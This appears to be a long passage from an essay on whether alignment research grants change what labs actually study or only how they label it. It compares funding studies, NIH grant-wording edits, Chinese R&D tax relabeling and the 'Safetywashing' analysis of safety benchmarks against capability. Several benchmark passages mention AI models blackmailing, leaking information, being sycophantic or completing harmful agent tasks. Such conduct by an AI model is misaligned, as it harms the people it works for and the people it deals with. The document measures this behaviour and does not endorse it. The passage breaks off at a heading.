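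RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* reports no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger or more abrupt changes of topic than open grants did. Researchers with either kind of grant changed topics gradually and by similar amounts.

Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus than the same researchers' other work. This may be because the grant paid for a real side project that hardly affected the rest of the lab. But researchers also decide which papers to credit to which grant, and they have good reason to credit only those on the funder's topic. Anyone evaluating an alignment grant should therefore look at everything the lab published, not only the papers in its report to the funder.

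In 2025, Brady and colleagues described initial results that suggested a "close alignment" between targeted funding and what researchers published. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the later finding, because grantees may have already been publishing on the funder's topic before the grant. In that case, the funder found suitable people and didn't need to redirect them.

The press described the result more strongly. Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape what gets researched* reported that targeted calls don't shift what scientists study in the longer term. RoRI was more careful, saying that the influence of targeted grants depends on the program and may not show up in publications, and that funders use "targeted" for programs with very different aims. If some programs redirected people and others didn't, an average across all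 of them could easily look like no effect.

Researchers can also compare a project's description with the papers that come out of it. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) makes this comparison for health programs run by the European Union and the NIH, and concludes that strategic funding clearly changed which projects the programs supported but had a more moderate effect on the resulting publications. It attributes the gap to constraints on how scientists produce health knowledge. Applicants may also have described their projects in the terms the funder wanted, which would produce the same gap. In either case, judging a program by its list of funded projects would overestimate how much the research had changed. The same is probably true of alignment programs whose staff help applicants explain the relevance of their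 work.

Another measure based on references comes from *The pivot penalty in research*, a 2025 paper in *Nature* about what happens when researchers move away from their earlier work. It compares the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that the same author cited before:

pivot size = 1 − cos(journals cited now, journals cited before)

Each list of journals is a set of counts, and cos is the cosine similarity used earlier for embeddings. A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions as its author's earlier work scores 0, and a paper that cites none of them scores 1. The measure doesn't need a call or a reference set of alignment papers, and rewriting a paper's abstract doesn't change its score.

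But journals are too broad a unit for this problem. Work on robustness, fairness and alignment often appears at the same few machine learning conferences. A robustness researcher who started studying whether models scheme might keep citing papers from those conferences and have a pivot size close to 0. Someone who repeated an old robustness test on a language model instead of an image classifier could score much higher, because vision and language researchers have separate conferences. For alignment grants, counting individual papers, datasets and baselines would be better than counting journals and conferences.

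Medicine also has a source of evidence that machine learning lacks, the standard subject headings that the National Library of Medicine gives biomedical papers. Software and human reviewers assign these headings, not the papers' authors. Mancuso and Broström wanted to check their measure against the headings but couldn't, because only two of their 21 calls were in medicine. *Specialisation and experience* suggests that future studies could use similar vocabularies from other fields, including the ACM Computing Classification System. That system would be less useful for detecting relabeling wherever authors choose their own categories.

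### Running such a study on alignment grants

The price Myers estimated probably doesn't apply to alignment. It partly reflects the cost of biomedical instruments, which can be more than $100,000 each, while machine learning researchers often don't need a new laboratory to change direction.

Myers's comparison of winners and losers would also be difficult to repeat. The NIH's divided budget created losers whose proposals were as good as the winners'. A private funder that picks the people it believes in creates no such group, and it may never reveal whom it turned down. The UK's Alignment Project is a better case to study because about 41 of its shortlisted applicants got help with their plans but presumably no grant. If AISI shared their names with researchers, a study could compare them with the winners and with the roughly 700 applicants who never reached the shortlist. If all the shortlisted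 applicants changed their experiments by similar amounts but the others didn't, the help with proposals may have mattered more than the money. AISI may also have shortlisted people who were already changing direction, so the study would need to match the groups on their earlier work.

A study of an open call would work better if it compared each grantee's papers with the part of the call that the grantee answered. A project that fits one of the 21 research areas in Open Philanthropy's call perfectly may have little in common with the other 20, so a comparison with the whole text would make a real change in the grantee's research look small.

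Machine learning researchers publish quickly, so a change in their work can appear within months. But papers from the first few months after a grant mostly report work started before it, and a three-year average would combine them with experiments on several later generations of models. A study of alignment grants should probably use dates of first release, group papers by month or quarter, and analyze the earliest ones separately. To learn whether a change lasted, it would still have to wait until the grants ended, since the fading that Myers found took four to five years.

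Hiring by AI companies can also distort the results, because researchers who join company labs may stop publishing. Suppose ten robustness researchers win alignment grants, and five change their research while the other five change only their introductions. If companies then hire three of the five who changed, and those three stop publishing, the remaining papers come from two researchers who changed and five who didn't. A study of those papers would make the program look much worse than it was. The program could instead look better than it was if companies hired mostly people who had kept to their old research. Evaluators should therefore record where grantees went, and not assume that those who stopped publishing didn't change their research.

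Comparison researchers may also have help that the evaluator can't see. A lab without a safety grant may get free computing from a company, or its students may do similar work as interns. Any difference between funded and unfunded labs would then be smaller than the true effect of the funding.

The field's move to language models is the hardest of these problems to deal with, because recent alignment calls are mostly about language models. If a researcher switched for ordinary commercial reasons, their papers would become more similar to such a call even if they had never read it. Subtracting the shift among non-applicants probably wouldn't remove this effect, since the call attracts people who are switching. Evaluators could start the comparison after both groups had begun working on language models, but that would leave fewer years of earlier papers, and some younger researchers would have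 none.

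## Checking changed words against independent records

Studies of grantees mostly measure change in titles, abstracts and references, which the grantees write themselves. A stricter check compares changes in wording with practice records, which show what researchers did and weren't written to justify the funding. The best examples come from outside machine learning: American researchers who removed words their government disliked, and Chinese firms that added a label the Chinese government rewarded.

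### Health grants that lost words in 2025

Each year, the NIH reports how much it spends on more than 300 categories of research, such as cancer or minority health. Software assigns the categories by reading each grant's title, abstract, aims and statement of public health relevance. In March 2025, the agency told its staff to review grants for language about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) before releasing money. If a project didn't support DEI activities but its text contained DEI language, staff had to ask for a version without that language. A federal court struck down the instructions that June.

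Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, followed 37,790 continuing grants through these reviews. In 2024, 5,461 summaries used terms from a screening list the NIH later adopted. A year later, 39.7% of them used none of those terms, compared with less than 0.1% over the previous year. The share was 27.8% for grants the NIH renewed on time and 54.6% for those it renewed more than 90 days late. The editors paid attention to meaning and usually left phrases such as "a minority of cells" alone.

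Projects often left the official count when their summaries changed. In the category for racial and ethnic minority health, 99.4% of continuing projects with unchanged summaries stayed, compared with 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population. All of the projects that dropped the name kept their funding. The published total for the category fell from $2.6 billion to $1.9 billion in a year. Among the grants that Xie and colleagues analyzed, about a fifth of the net fall came from projects that stopped naming a population and also left the category. Someone who saw only the published totals couldn't distinguish that part of the fall from research that had ended.

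### Did the research change too?

Xie and colleagues checked records that the 2025 review didn't govern: who had enrolled in a project's clinical trials, whom the trials' entry rules named, and which subject headings the National Library of Medicine had given the project's older articles. They treat a change in a project's summary as a change in how the research was described, unless these records show the same change, in which case the research itself may have changed.

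They first checked whether grants that named a population enrolled more of its members in their trials. When a new grant's title named Black populations, the share of Black participants in its trials was 60 percentage points higher than for grants that didn't name them. When the name appeared only in the abstract or relevance statement, the share was 30 points higher. These figures come from the 2% of new grants whose trials had posted the necessary data.

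The editors seem to have relied more on a project's wording than on its research. They were more likely to remove a name if it appeared in the same sentence as words on a list of suspect terms. When Xie and colleagues used the text to predict which names would remain, adding information about whether a project really studied the named population hardly improved the prediction.

They then examined 20 projects whose summaries had lost the name although older practice records clearly showed research involving the population. Seventeen of them had lost the category. Two reviewers read the 2024 summary, articles and trial records for each of these 20 projects and 30 comparison projects, mixed together, without knowing which had lost the category. The reviewers judged that all 50 had met the category's definition in 2024.

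Every project passed the first review, so it wasn't very informative. A second review covered 50 randomly chosen losses, of which 42 met the definition and 8 had only involved the population, for example by enrolling its members. Two of the three people who took part in the reviews were authors of the study, and all three knew its aims.

So most of these projects were minority health research before the edits, but it is much less clear whether they still were afterwards. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of the 20 projects and the random 50. In 49 of the 70, the edit changed an aim, an intervention or something similar concerning the population, and in 20 it changed only the wording. Read alone, 63 of the new summaries no longer met the definition, so the software had classified the new text correctly. A facet comparison of the two summaries would probably also have recorded a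 change of content in most cases.

The practice records changed less. The table compares grants whose summaries dropped a population's name with grants whose summaries stayed the same, up to September 2026.

| | Name dropped | Summary unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Active trials that someone later stopped or suspended | 4.5% (8 of 179) | 2.5% (13 of 529) |
| Trials whose entry rules stopped naming the population | 15.6% (7 of 45) | 4.8% (5 of 105) |
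| Cases with a new trial naming the population | 6.4% | 6.2% |

New trials that named the population were almost equally common in both groups, and the difference in stopped trials could easily be chance. The difference in entry rules is larger, but it comes from seven trials in one group and five in the other, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 24.7 points. Entry rules are also text, so a researcher who was nervous about the summary might have reworded them in the trial registration too, without changing the research.

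Xie and colleagues conclude that the edited record can't show whether the research changed. They found little evidence about current work. In the random sample, only 9 of the 50 projects had articles or trial records from 2025–2026 that showed research meeting the definition, and for 8 of those 9 the work dated from before 2025. But only 3 of the 10 comparison projects in that review had such evidence, so a lack of recent records doesn't mean that the research stopped.

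### Words removed after 2003

Researchers had removed words from NIH grants before. In 2003, members of Congress attacked several grants for research on sexual behavior, and the NIH received a list of more than 250 grants. It reviewed them all and withdrew none. For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the researchers involved and later surveyed all 162, of whom 82 replied.

Of those who replied, 51% said they now left "red flag" words out of titles and abstracts. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". If the study stayed the same, this is a very clear case of relabeling. Beyond wording, 7% reframed their studies in ways they thought less sensitive, for instance by avoiding stigmatized groups, and 17% dropped studies or chose not to renew them.

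Most of the researchers considered the wording changes cosmetic, but one told Kempner that a program officer's suggestions about language could amount to "doing a different project". As with the New Zealand health researchers, an outsider who heard only that a scientist had changed a proposal to suit the funder couldn't tell whether the change was cosmetic or substantive.

Kempner noted that the missing words also made it hard to use a keyword search to check whether funding for sexuality research had fallen. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with grants that had named a population and following each one across versions, so a project stayed in their study even if a later version left the name out.

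### Economists and the flagged words

The same political pressure reached people who had no grant summary to edit. In early 2025, the press published a list of 197 terms that US agencies were flagging, such as "women" and "climate crisis". In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) compared economists at universities that depend heavily on federal research money with those at universities that depend on it less. They collected 28,081 working papers released between January 2020 and June 2026. Economists post working papers before journal review, much as machine learning researchers post preprints, so changes show up quickly.

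Many of the flagged words have other meanings in economics, where "equity" often means shares in a company. A language model therefore judged whether each flagged word in an abstract concerned gender, race or the environment. After the list appeared, the share of papers using a flagged word in one of these senses fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities relative to the others. That is a large drop, since only about 11% of all the papers used a flagged word this way, but the result is borderline (p = 0.052). There was no such drop in the share of papers using a flagged word when all meanings were counted.

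The government doesn't control the content of working papers, and the decline remained when Rohner and colleagues left out papers that acknowledged federal funding. They think economists were censoring themselves. They then tried to find out whether the economists had changed their research or only their wording.

Rohner and colleagues tested the full text of papers, which would have stayed the same outside the abstract if economists had reworded only their abstracts. They found no change in the share of papers that used flagged words at least as often per page as the typical paper had before 2025. The share that used them at a rate only the top tenth of papers had reached before 2025 fell by 2.0 percentage points (p = 0.097). This is weak evidence that the change went beyond abstracts, though economists can reword the body of a paper too.

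The other test separated papers whose core question concerned gender, race or the environment from papers where the topic was peripheral. Each group accounted for about half of the drop, with 1.5 points from the first (p = 0.14) and 1.2 points from the second (p = 0.11). Neither figure is statistically significant by itself.

Even a precise result here would have been hard to interpret, because the study counted a paper only if its abstract used a flagged word in the relevant sense. An economist who kept studying the same question about gender but removed every flagged word would have looked the same as one who had dropped it. Xie and colleagues cite this study as evidence that economists changed content as well as words, which seems too confident.

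Rohner and colleagues also ran a more informative check, in which the language model identified each paper's topic without using the list of flagged words. This check helps little with gender and race, because 85% of the papers on those topics already used a flagged word. But only 25% of papers on the environment did, so economists could easily write about that topic without flagged words. At the more dependent universities, the use of flagged environmental words fell by 1.0 point relative to other American universities (p = 0.061), while work on the topic hardly changed. That looks like relabeling, although the estimates are imprecise.

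All of these tests use what the economists wrote. Comparing the datasets they analyzed before and after 2025 would be closer to a record of what they did, and would help show whether someone who stopped writing about "women" had also stopped studying them.

### Ordinary expenses relabeled as research

China gives a large tax cut to firms that spend enough on research and development (R&D). From 2008, a qualifying high-tech firm paid 15% income tax instead of 25%. To qualify, it had to spend at least 3%, 4% or 6% of its sales on R&D, with the lowest threshold for the largest firms. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) used tax records to estimate how much of the reported spending was real.

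Many Chinese firms reported R&D spending just above the threshold for their size. That alone doesn't show relabeling, because a firm might really have spent more to qualify. But accounting rules in China put R&D under administrative expenses, along with items like office equipment and business travel, so if a firm relabels travel costs as R&D, its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount.

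Chen and colleagues found such a fall exactly at the thresholds. For large firms, other administrative expenses dropped by 0.8% of sales. For a large firm with sales of 1 billion yuan, that is 8 million yuan, or about a quarter of the 30 million yuan of R&D it needed to qualify. A firm's expenses did not drop at the thresholds for firms of other sizes, and the researchers found no sign that firms had manipulated their sales or other kinds of expenses.

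The drop isn't itself an estimate of relabeling, because firms that choose to qualify may differ from those that don't. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which firms can reach the threshold by doing more R&D, by relabeling, or by some of both. They adjusted it until the simulated firms resembled the real ones, and calculated

relabeled share = (reported R&D − real R&D) / reported R&D

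The average was 24.2%, with firms ranging from 4.3% at the 10th percentile to 42.3% at the 90th. The estimate seems to describe firms that raised their reported R&D to qualify, since other firms in the model have no reason to relabel. The estimate comes from large firms, which did more than 80% of the R&D.

Some of the drop may reflect real decisions, such as cutting office costs to pay for research, or more careful accounting. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop did, they estimated that relabeling was slightly more costly for firms, and their other main estimates hardly changed.

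The firms that qualified also increased their real R&D, by 16.4% for the median firm. A machine learning lab could do the same, using part of an alignment grant for new experiments and part for old ones under a new name. But the 24.2% figure can't be applied to alignment research, because a lab has no fixed set of accounts from which a relabeled project would visibly disappear, and no exact amount of alignment work qualifies it for a grant.

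### Adding a label may differ from removing one

The Chinese firms are the closest match to alignment in one respect, because they added a label to win money, while the American health researchers and economists were under pressure to stop using certain words. Both kinds of change can make a count misleading. Xie and colleagues point out that when a funder asks researchers to add or remove words, the new wording will look like a change in the science.

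But relabeling may be easier to detect when a word is removed than when one is added. If a grant summary stops naming Black patients, a trial that still enrolls them is direct evidence that the work continues. If a robustness lab starts to describe its work as alignment, an investigator has to show that the lab has not started new work, and the lab may have run new experiments without publishing them.

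Adding a label also commits researchers to more than leaving something out does. A summary that omits a population can still be accurate, but if researchers say their work reduces the risk of deceptive AI, someone could test that claim. In practice this may not deter many people from relabeling their work, because "alignment" is so vague.

A new label often brings new money, which can pay for new work. The health researchers got nothing extra for deleting words. Real change might therefore be more likely to follow an added label than a removed one, but these studies don't test that.

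Changing the words helps only if the funder bases its decision on them. In 2025, grants that named sexual and gender minorities were terminated much more often than their vocabulary would predict. A public list records 46.7% of them as terminated at some point, compared with 4.8% of all grants, though most of those terminations may have been reversed. After adjusting for the number of suspect terms, the NIH institute and the type of grant, Xie and colleagues put the difference at 37.8 percentage points. They think the grants were targeted for the population they named, so rewording couldn't have satisfied the critics. It would be similarly hard to satisfy a safety funder that examines the experiments by rewriting the introduction.

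### Practice records in machine learning

Machine learning has no equivalent of a trial registry that covers most experiments, but it does leave other records. The table applies Xie and colleagues' rule to these records by analogy, to suggest where to look. The health study doesn't show how well any of them would work.

| Record | What it suggests if it hasn't changed | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
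| Code history | The new results come from the old experiment, perhaps with new settings | A lab can use the same training code to study a new question |
| Datasets | The lab is measuring the same behavior as before | Researchers can ask something new of old data, such as what a model computes when it fails |
| Threat model (who the attacker is and what they can do) | The lab is defending against the same opponent | Authors may reuse an old description after changing the attack |
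| Baselines | The lab is trying to beat the same methods at the same task | A new question may have no established methods, so researchers borrow old ones |
| Models tested | The lab is still studying the same systems | A small, old model may be the cheapest way to study a new problem |
| Earlier versions of a preprint | If the results stay the same while the title and abstract change, only the account has changed | A lab that relabeled its work before posting it leaves no earlier version |

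Preprint versions are the closest equivalent to the grant summaries that Xie and colleagues compared. Suppose a lab posts a paper in March about defending image classifiers against noise. In September, after a funding call, it posts a second version with "aligned" vision systems in the title. If every number in the results is the same, the lab has relabeled that paper. This conclusion applies only to that paper, since the lab's next project could be quite different.

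Code history is useful because programmers keep it mainly for their own work. Version-control software stores each change with a date and a short description, so an outsider may be able to see whether a lab wrote its experiment before the call came out. But many labs release only a cleaned-up copy when the paper appears, and authors can rewrite the dates and descriptions. A large change in the code can also mean very little, since someone may have just renamed the files or had a language model rewrite the program without changing what it computes.

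Threat models and baselines appear in the paper itself, so they are less independent of its framing, and a lab can write a new threat model in an afternoon. If the paper now assumes a model that tries to deceive its overseers, but the code still adds noise to pictures, the threat model is part of the relabeling. The attack code is better evidence than the paper's description of the attack.

Labs also change datasets and models for ordinary reasons, such as when a company withdraws the model they were using, so these records need a comparison group too. Even among the health grants whose summaries didn't change, 4.8% of the trials stopped naming the population in their entry rules.

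Records will often be missing. Xie and colleagues could test whether the project studied the population for only 22.3% of the edited health grants. Machine learning labs choose whether to release code, and a lab that had relabeled its work would have some reason to withhold it. But company labs often keep code private for commercial reasons, so missing code isn't evidence of relabeling.

Repeating the first step of the health study would also help establish what the label normally indicates. Researchers could take papers by people who have always worked on alignment and compare the datasets and attacks in those with "alignment" in the title with those in papers that mention it only in the abstract. If the word predicts nothing about the experiments even there, its appearance in a robustness paper is little evidence of what that lab did.

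Funders can get better records than outsiders can. A funder could ask each applicant for a copy of the lab's code from the day the call for proposals opened, then compare it with the code behind the first paper that credits the grant.

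## Testing whether safety benchmarks measure more than capability

Code and datasets can show whether a lab is still running its old experiments, but not whether the results have much to do with safety. To argue that they do, labs often cite a model's scores on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks. If more capable models get better safety scores anyway, a lab can report progress on safety when all it did was train a larger model.

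In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether dozens of safety benchmarks measure more than capability. Dan Hendrycks, who helped create the X-Risk Sheet, contributed the idea. The team use "safetywashing", a term from a forum, more narrowly than the person who coined it. They mean presenting a technique as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves everything else. They say one cause is the wish to appeal to grantmakers.

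### How the test works

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. A model that does well on one of these usually does well on the others, so a single number can summarize most of the differences between models. To calculate this number, they rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most from model to model. This sum is the model's capability score, and it accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the rescaled scores.

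Next, they reversed the scores on some safety benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model, then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark. The Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and a safety ranking is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The table shows the calculation for five invented models, with two general benchmarks (knowledge and math) and two safety benchmarks.

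| Model | Knowledge | Math | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | −1.93 | 35 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 25 | −0.73 | 30 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 20 | −0.47 | 45 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 45 | 1.20 | 55 | 70 |
| E | 70 | 50 | 1.93 | 60 | 45 |

When there are only two general benchmarks and they rise together, principal component analysis gives them equal weight. Model D is 0.71 standard deviations above the mean on knowledge and 0.99 above it on math, so its capability score is (0.71 + 0.99) / √2, or 1.20. With n models, and d as the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

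ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The truthfulness ranking differs from the capability ranking only in the order of A and B. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. For jailbreak resistance they add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.30. A company that replaced model A with model E could announce a large gain in truthfulness but not in jailbreak resistance, where there would be no gain.

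Ren and colleagues write these correlations as percentages, so 90% means a correlation of 0.90, not that capability explains 90% of the score. They treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

### Results for the models of 2024

All the language models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't cover newer ones. The table gives the correlations for chat models, except in the row on images.

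| Area | Safety scores that rose with capability | Safety scores that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench 78.7%, Chatbot Arena 62.1% | |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY 88.8%, GPQA 77.7% | |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice 81.2% | TruthfulQA, written answers scored only for truth 32.8% |
| Calibration | Brier score 95.5% | RMS calibration error 20.1% |
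| Robustness, language | ANLI 81.5%, AdvGLUE 65.5%, AdvGLUE++ 45.8% | Jailbreaks: GCG −28.4%, human-written −31.4%, TAP −42.8% |
| Robustness, images | ImageNet-A 97.9% | PGD attack −41.8% |
| Bias | BBQ with full information 76.8%, Winogender 75.6% | Discrim-Eval 33.2%, CrowS-Pairs 28.5%, BBQ with missing information −37.3% |
| Ethics | ETHICS 82.2% | MACHIAVELLI −49.9%, sycophancy −66.8% |
| Weapons knowledge | | WMDP −81.1% to −87.5% |

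Scores on the benchmarks with "alignment" in their description closely tracked capability. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. On MT-Bench, a language model grades conversations in a way meant to match human preferences. People prefer competent answers, so more capable models score higher on both. Scores on most bias benchmarks tracked capability less closely, although some alignment researchers doubt that research on bias belongs in their field.

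Robustness benchmarks gave very different results depending on the kind of attack. ANLI and ImageNet-A are fixed collections of examples that fooled earlier models, and newer models get more of them right as general capability improves. AdvGLUE adds typos and paraphrases to ordinary language tests, but scores on those tests had a 61.7% correlation with general capability without the changes, so the attacks made little difference. Jailbreaks and PGD, which makes small calculated changes to an image, target weaknesses that more capable models still had. Readers can therefore infer little from the word "robustness" in a paper's title about which kind of result to expect.

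The scoring method can affect a benchmark's correlation with capability as much as the questions do. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that can lead a model to repeat common misconceptions. When models wrote their own answers and a judge scored them only for truth, the correlation was low. A model can score well on truth alone by answering "I have no comment". When the answers also had to be informative, the correlation rose to 72.9%.

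Calibration shows why this happens. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of this, combines two quantities:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement

For a model that always reports the same confidence, the refinement term of the Brier score is p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers it gets right. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always claims to be 60% sure, while another is right 90% of the time and always claims to be 90% sure. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their RMS calibration error, which leaves out the refinement term, is zero. But the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second has 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the second model seems better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Ren and colleagues compared both the Brier score and RMS calibration error with accuracy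 on the same test instead of with their capability score.

The BBQ bias test has two versions. One leaves out information needed to answer the question, so a model may fall back on a stereotype. The other supplies the answer, so it mostly tests reading comprehension, and BBQ's designers included it only for comparison. Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported scores on this version as a safety result.

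The WMDP results need a different reading because their correlation with capability is negative. The benchmark tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and models that know less are scored as safer. More capable models knew more and so scored worse. The scores track capability closely, but a company can't improve its score just by building a more capable model.

### Safety research as a separate goal

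Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks could make a general improvement in capability look like progress on safety. They propose to define safety research as a set of goals "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". They also recommend that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that developers claim a safety gain only when safety improves relative to general capability. Hendrycks, a member of the team, was the first author of two of the benchmarks that correlated strongly with capability, ETHICS and ImageNet-A.

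Ren and colleagues also conclude that people are bad at predicting from argument alone which safety benchmarks correlate with capability. One can argue convincingly that robustness is separate from capability because it concerns rare failures, or that it is the same thing because a more intelligent system shouldn't fall for simple tricks. The data supported each argument for some benchmarks, which is a good reason not to rely on a paper's persuasive introduction. But they also call alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research on machine learning, which seems too strong. Much of that theory is about systems more capable than any they tested, and they acknowledge that current alignment benchmarks may not capture the dangers it describes.

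### Newer models

Later studies have extended parts of the test. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures whether models acting as agents tend toward dangerous behavior in areas such as cybersecurity. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability with LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues had examined as an alignment benchmark, so the same leaderboard can apparently be used to measure either.

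In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models released in 2024 and 2025 and later added more models. They measured capability with GPQA and MMLU, two sets of exam-style questions. Their safety measures included how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios and how well it resisted jailbreaks.

| Safety measure | Correlation with capability, first 21 models | Correlation with capability, larger set |
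|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 (41 models) |

All four figures are below the 40% cutoff, so on these measures more capable models still weren't reliably safer. In both rows, the change from the first set to the larger one could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues also found that a safety benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on how the benchmark is scored. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of what an AI agent did and says whether each was safe. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU scores when they averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they counted only the safe records that the model recognized as safe. Under the benchmark's official scoring, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

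A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, and it counts a failed attempt as safe. Of the 18 models Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B got the best AgentHarm score and the second-worst GPQA score. It may have refused more often than the others, or been too weak to complete the tasks.

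The benchmarks that pass may also have little in common. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used Ren and colleagues' data and code to compare nine benchmarks that it considered resistant to safetywashing. Many were almost unrelated to one another, though the three jailbreak tests agreed closely. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same capability tended to rank models in a similar order, but those for the same safety concept did not. The study does not attribute this to poor design, since a safety concept may cover several different properties. For a grant officer, a good result on one safety benchmark is therefore weak evidence about results on another with the same label.

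### Can a benchmark track capability and still matter?

More capable models may be less likely to misread an instruction and delete a company's records. If so, a benchmark for this mistake would fail the test even though the mistake is dangerous.

Ren and colleagues would probably reply that companies will reduce this hazard anyway as they build better models, so safety researchers should work on problems that will remain. In the forum post *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), adamk, Ren and colleagues make this argument. They intend the test for benchmarks on which researchers compete to raise the score, and they exempt "diagnostic" benchmarks, which people use to find out whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

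That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but work on a capability-related hazard may still be safety research, since people could be hurt before better models arrive. A high correlation may also mean only that the benchmark measures its subject badly (adamk and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote), in which case the remedy is a better benchmark.

### The choice of models

A commenter on the post, shash42, objected that the correlations describe how AI has developed so far, not the benchmarks. Newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability did not itself improve safety. If companies began to remove weapons knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could turn from negative to positive even if its questions stayed the same. Someone could also get the correlation they want by choosing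 which models to include.

One of the post's authors, adamk, largely agreed, calling the correlations a practical starting point that researchers should recalculate as training methods change, ideally with models trained in similar ways. The correlations can depend on how models were trained. In the original study, resistance to human-written jailbreaks had a correlation of −31.4% among chat models but −79.2% among base models, which developers have not yet trained to hold a conversation.

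The results for images may have a similar problem. Ren and colleagues tested ImageNet-A mostly on ordinary models and PGD on models trained to resist attacks. Many of the latter were the same few designs trained against attacks of different strengths. Training against stronger attacks usually lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat, so the negative correlation for PGD may partly come from the choice of models.

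Correlations between benchmarks are also less reliable when few models are tested. Wang and colleagues at first saw a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even with 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 70%, assuming the models are independent. Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models probably weren't, since eight were different sizes of Qwen 1.5. The results near 90% are fairly secure, but there is little reason to treat 38% and 45% differently.

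Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked about the size of the differences between models. If every model scores between 40 and 42, a benchmark can have a 90% correlation with capability, yet no developer would have an impressive gain to advertise. adamk agreed that the variation in scores matters too.

### A method is not its benchmark

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that its designers hoped would help with research on scalable oversight, which is about supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. In one such experiment, a person who can't answer a question might try to reach the truth by questioning a model that can. Because the benchmark's questions are hard and have known answers, researchers can use them to measure how much this procedure helps the person. The 77.7% correlation for GPQA has no bearing on how much it helps.

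Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing one model's scores before and after applying their technique. Even the Brier score may be adequate for this. Ren and colleagues reply that such conventions don't last once a benchmark becomes popular. Early research on image corruption used measures that adjusted for general ability, but later work gradually returned to unadjusted ones.

Their reply is a good argument for better benchmarks, but it can't show that a particular technique improved only capability. They come close to claiming this when they say that many scalable oversight methods "tend to be repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement". To support that, they would need to test the methods. An outsider can do a simple version of this test if a paper reports general scores for the same model with and without the technique. If those scores rose as much as the safety score,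 the technique probably did little specifically for safety.

### What the test can say about relabeling

The test uses only scores, so a lab can't improve its result by rewriting a paper's introduction. This makes it a useful complement to text comparisons, which new vocabulary can distort. However, the test covers only part of the field. Ren and colleagues left out research on model transparency, among other areas, because it had no well-established benchmarks. The test therefore provides little evidence about interpretability, the largest subfield in Silva and Oduro's count.

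A benchmark's correlation with capability also can't show whether a lab changed direction, so using it to look for relabeling can pick out the wrong lab. Suppose one lab has defended image classifiers against the PGD attack since 2018 and now adds a paragraph about alignment to the same experiment. Its benchmark passes, with a correlation of −41.8%, although the lab has only relabeled its work (Silva and Oduro would class it as reliability research). A second lab, which used to study medical scans, wins a grant, drops that work and starts to study scalable oversight, using accuracy on GPQA as its measure of success. It has a new question, new methods and new data, but its benchmark fails, with a correlation of 77.7%.

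## Disputed cases in interpretability, robustness and fairness

Critics of robustness and fairness research usually ask whether researchers have relabeled their old work as safety research. An outsider can check this by comparing a lab's papers with its earlier ones. In interpretability, the more prominent complaint is that safety researchers took ideas from older fields and renamed them. Checking this requires comparing their papers with what others had already published, rather than with their own earlier work, because many of the people accused were new to the field and had nothing to relabel.

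### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

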